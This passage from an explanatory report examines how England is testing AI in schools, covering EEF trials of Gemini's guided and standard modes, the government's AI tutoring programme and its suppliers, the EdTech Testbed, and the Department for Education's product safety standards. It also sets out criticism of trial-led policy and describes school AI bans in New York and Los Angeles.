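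These decisions need different amounts of evidence. Locking school accounts to guided mode costs little and is easy to undo, so even a fairly uncertain sign of harm from standard mode could justify it. Replacing homework software that already works is more disruptive, so a school should first want to see a clear gain and records showing that pupils kept using the chatbot.

The trials will be much less useful to a primary school, or to an English department deciding whether pupils may draft essays with AI. A good result for Gemini would not justify buying a different company's AI tutor, although that company might well cite the result in its advertising.

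The EEF expected its first findings in 2027, but some could come later. It published the Aila results in October 2026, about ten months after the end of the term in which teachers used the tool. At that pace, a trial that finished in July 2027 would report around May 2028, when the Year 10 pupils who took part will be sitting their GCSEs, so the advice on revision would come too late for them. The EEF has asked for faster reporting this time, and the Behavioural Insights Team's short trial could finish early.

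### AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027

The government is working to a tighter deadline. On 26 January 2026, in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, it promised schools AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027. The tools are meant to help pupils whose families can't afford private tutors. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5, a "strong pass", in both English and maths GCSE in 2024–25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils.

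| Date | EEF fund | Government's AI tutoring tools |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | | Programme announced |
| April 2026 | | Companies invited to bid |
| June 2026 | Fund opens | Eight suppliers chosen |
| Summer 2026 onwards | Bidding, then trials announced in November | Development and testing with schools |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Trials planned | Development and testing due to continue |
| By the end of 2027 | First findings, if the June schedule holds | Tools due to be available to schools |

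The figure of 450,000 pupils a year is a maximum, and the government has used it inconsistently. In January, it covered pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11. In April, in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the government asked for tools for Years 9 and 10 only. The government's programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, gives 450,000 for Years 9 and 10, but those two year groups would have about 300,000 eligible pupils if all three have similar numbers.

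The tools will cover English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. They should adapt to each pupil, follow the national curriculum and show teachers which topics pupils haven't understood.

#### Who is developing them

The government chose Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity as AI tutoring development partners in mid-June, as Kenney reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. The contracts were worth £300,000 each before VAT, or £2.4 million in total, almost as much as the EEF's whole fund. Some accounts mention six partners because Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) covers only the six UK companies.

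Kenney (2026) reports in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* that Google left within weeks and PA Consulting took its place. The government would not discuss the negotiations but said it could not offer one supplier better terms than the others. Google did not answer Kenney's questions. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had awarded the contracts. When Kenney reported this, it was unclear whether the Department for Education would take over the whole programme.

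DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* describes the eight contracts as research contracts for developing early versions of the tools and a common quality standard. The government will share the standard with other companies, while each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype. The contracts do not cover supplying the tools to schools, so the government would have to buy the finished tools through a separate process. The EEF's findings could still influence that purchase if they arrive in time.

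#### How the government will test them

The government is developing benchmarks that score an AI model's replies to typical classroom exchanges, using criteria it is writing with teachers. The benchmarks can identify an AI tutor that gets algebra wrong or handles a worrying message badly, but they can't measure whether pupils learn, because a tutor could give excellent replies that few pupils read. For now, the government does not intend schools to use the benchmarks to choose products.

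At the end of the pilot, suppliers will also report on how their tools affected pupils and teachers. They have an interest in good results, so these reports will need an independent check. The government has promised one through trials in schools, some of them in its national programme for testing classroom technology.

Ministers cited EEF research to show how much tutoring can help. One-to-one tuition added about five months' progress on average in those studies, but the tutors were adults working intensively. Becky Francis, the EEF's chief executive, told Chantler-Hicks that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

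#### What tutors object to

The Tutors' Association, which has more than 1,500 individual members, wants the government to consult tutors and test the tools on a smaller scale before a national launch. Carl Morris, its vice-president, told Kenney that designing a tool with teachers does not guarantee that a teacher will be involved when a child uses it. John Nichols, the president, said a single teacher couldn't check every conversation in detail. If a pupil told the AI about abuse at home, an adult might not find out. The association is also uneasy that the government is aiming the scheme at disadvantaged children.

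The Tutor Trust, a tutoring charity, welcomed teachers' involvement but said AI works only alongside face-to-face support. Human tutors checked every message in Eedi's trials, the best UK evidence on AI tutoring, so the results do not show that pupils would do as well without supervision. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* on that work and a second trial of AI in live maths tutoring describe a trade-off between the cost of human tutors and the value of a personal connection. Removing the tutors would save most of the money, but schools would then be using a system the trials did not test.

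Susan Acland-Hood, the Department for Education's most senior official, told MPs that the tools would complement teaching and that the government would drop them if they did not work. She expected pupils to use them outside lessons, for example for homework. The government plans to test the tools under a teacher's supervision, which leaves a gap because pupils may mostly use them when no teacher is there.

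Verian's trial could help to fill that gap. The EEF's fund excludes purpose-built tutors, but Verian will test a guided chatbot for homework with one of the same year groups. If most pupils stop using Gemini's Guided Learning after two weeks, the tutoring suppliers should worry that pupils will stop using their tools too. A small effect on test scores would be weaker evidence about those tools, because a tutor that follows the curriculum and reports to the teacher might work better than Gemini.

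The tools may not narrow the gap between richer and poorer pupils. In January, the government said the tools would help those who need it most and push the most able further. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained most from Guided Learning.

### The EdTech Testbed

The government's national EdTech Testbed evaluates specific products for schools and colleges, including AI tools. In January, the government announced £23 million to expand it to more than 1,000 schools and colleges. The Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* describes the testbed's aim as basing the development and purchase of these products more firmly on evidence.

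In the first stage, the Department for Education will appoint a research partner for up to 100 rapid evaluations, and the EEF will advise on methods. In the second, the EEF will spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials, or other robust evaluations, of the most promising products. That is about £470,000 each if it funds all 15.

The second stage is important because the first will probably pick some products by luck. If 1,000 schools each took part in one of 100 evaluations, each product would be tested in about ten schools, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on test scores. Even if none of the 100 products worked, two or three would probably show a statistically significant benefit by chance. A larger trial should expose most of these false positives before schools spend much money on them.

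Schools can't rely on companies for good evidence about their products. In a year-long pilot by the EdTech Evidence Board, which the Department for Education funds, trained reviewers judged evidence from a small number of companies against the criteria in the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026). Lucas (2026) reports in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* that the pilot found the evidence was often "fragmented" and most claims about products were "impossible to substantiate". Evidence across the wider market may be even weaker, since companies with weak evidence have little reason to submit it for review.

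Ministers plan to certify products to help schools choose safe ones. In October, it was unclear whether companies would have to take part (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). Even a voluntary certificate would help schools compare the products that had one. But a safe product might not improve learning, so schools would need to know whether a certificate covered safety or learning.

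### What the safety standards already require

The Department for Education updated its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, on 19 January 2026, almost five months before the EEF opened its fund. They now cover pupils' thinking as well as matters such as privacy and harmful content. AI products for pupils should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should:

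- ask the pupil for a first step or an explanation of what they understand;
- start with hints and add detail gradually;
- show a full solution only after a genuine attempt;
- require extra effort or a teacher's approval to switch to a mode that gives answers more freely.

Products should also record when pupils use the software instead of working out answers themselves, and report it to teachers. Signs of this include revealing a solution, pasting in an answer or accepting a suggestion that completes most of one. A teacher could then see that Sam, the Year 9 pupil from earlier examples, had asked for a full answer to every biology question. The software would not detect answers he copied by hand from ChatGPT on his phone.

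The standards address some of the tutors' concerns, since products should alert a school's safeguarding lead to worrying messages. They are guidance rather than law, but the tutoring suppliers must meet them. The department wrote them for products used in education, so they will make little difference to a pupil with an ordinary chatbot account at home.

The evidence for these rules is mixed. The Turkish trial supports giving hints instead of answers during maths practice, and most of the successful tools at 19 universities required students to make an attempt first. But the rules also restrict worked solutions, which can help beginners. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, but that is probably when pupils least need a worked solution.

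The department says it may change the rules as evidence arrives, and the Behavioural Insights Team's trial could provide some. Pupils in the trial's standard-mode group will use a chatbot that probably gives answers more freely than the department wants. If they remember as much as pupils in guided mode, the rule against full answers will look less necessary for a short revision session.

The EEF told bidders to show how they would meet these same standards, so the team may have to justify using standard mode or restrict it. Enough restrictions would stop the trial from showing what happens when pupils use an ordinary chatbot at home.

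### Google's grant and the trials of Gemini

Google.org has given the EEF $2.4 million (£1.8 million) over three years for the guidance tool and the research behind it. The plans for two of the three trials also include Google's Gemini. The grant is separate from the fund that pays for the trials, and neither the grant nor Gemini's inclusion shows that Google has influenced them. The grant is also small compared with the EEF's public funding, equal to about 1.3% of the government's 2022 grant alone. But readers may reasonably ask how the EEF would handle a bad result for Gemini.

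The main safeguard is that outside research teams, none of which makes the chatbots, will run the trials. The EEF also publishes study plans and every result, so a poor result for Gemini would be hard to hide.

The EEF sometimes lets the people who develop an idea also test it. For example, it is paying the Behavioural Insights Team to evaluate a trial of Copilot guidance that the team wrote for college teachers. For the pupil trials, the November announcement mentions no role for Google or Microsoft in designing the studies or analysing the data.

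These safeguards apply more to the trial reports than to the advice based on them. If standard Gemini lowers scores, the EEF will have to decide how prominently to say so in a tool that Google.org paid for. It could reassure teachers by naming the funder beside any advice about Gemini and by saying publicly whether Google can comment on drafts.

The education secretary said in *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that her department had worked with firms including Google and Microsoft on its earlier safety framework. These companies know how their products work, so excluding them would have been a mistake, but their involvement makes independent trials more important.

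### What trials can leave out

Some critics object more to how much England relies on trials than to who pays for them. Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession*, argues that the EEF's success has narrowed what education researchers study. She accepts that trials can show rigorously whether something works, but worries that researchers choose what to measure, and that questions about childhood, relationships and inequality get less attention than test scores.

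She thinks AI makes this more serious because it is becoming part of how children grow up. She wants to know what happens to their development when they no longer need to do a task themselves. She also points out that years of trials have not solved educational disadvantage.

The EEF's fund partly answers her, because it focuses on pupils handing over their thinking to AI rather than on whether one product beats another. But trials lasting a few weeks cannot show how a child who has used AI since primary school will differ at 18.

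Her point about disadvantage is less persuasive as a criticism of trials. Nobody knows how wide the gap would be without the programmes that trials have identified, and schools can do only so much about low family income. Her point is a better argument against expecting any tool, including an AI tutor, to close the gap.

Studies that follow thousands of children for years would provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than trials, but they could reveal changes that researchers could then investigate in a trial. Such studies were unlikely to be funded under the EEF's tender, so the government's two new university research centres might be a better place for them.

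*Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises a more political criticism by Ben Williamson. He argues that the government has gone from prototypes to pilots, with a national standard for AI tutoring expected to follow, while treating AI as less contested than it is, and that it deserves wider democratic debate. Trials cannot settle that debate, because parents might not want their children to spend evenings talking to an AI tutor even if it raised their maths scores. MPs have begun to discuss some of these issues in the Commons Education Committee's inquiry into AI and education technology, which opened in February 2026, according to POST. Leaton Gray gave evidence in October.

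### Whether to wait

Before the EEF opened its fund, Tom Richmond argued in *EducAItion, educAItion, educAItion* (2025), a report for the Social Market Foundation think tank, that the government's guidance on AI paid too little attention to learning, as opposed to performance. He urged ministers to be more careful in advising schools to adopt AI, to protect the processes through which pupils learn.

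The government's January standards address part of his complaint, because they discourage products that do pupils' work for them. But a week later, ministers announced a date for the AI tutoring tools before testing them. Acland-Hood's promise to drop the tools if they fail would be more convincing if the government said in advance what result would count as failure.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Most teenagers have already used generative AI, so a school that avoids it will not keep pupils away from it. Pupils with no help at home may lose most if a good AI tutor arrives late. But a school with decent homework software would lose little by waiting another year for Verian's results. Richmond's case is strongest against setting work with a chatbot in standard mode, because experiments in schools have given little reason to expect a benefit.

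Two large American school districts have been more cautious than England. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on pupils' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* American middle schools usually end at about age 14, so under New York's rule most Year 9 pupils in the Verian and Leeds trials would be too young to use AI at school, but the Year 10 pupils revising science could still use it.

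A ban is simpler than checking every product, and it protects lesson time, but it does not stop pupils from using a chatbot on their phones after school, when they do their homework. The Behavioural Insights Team's trial could help to show what pupils would lose if schools banned AI. If pupils who revise in guided mode remember no more than those who revise without AI, schools could keep chatbots out of revision lessons with little loss to learning. If they remember more, a ban would deprive pupils of that benefit, and those who have no one to help them at home might miss it most.
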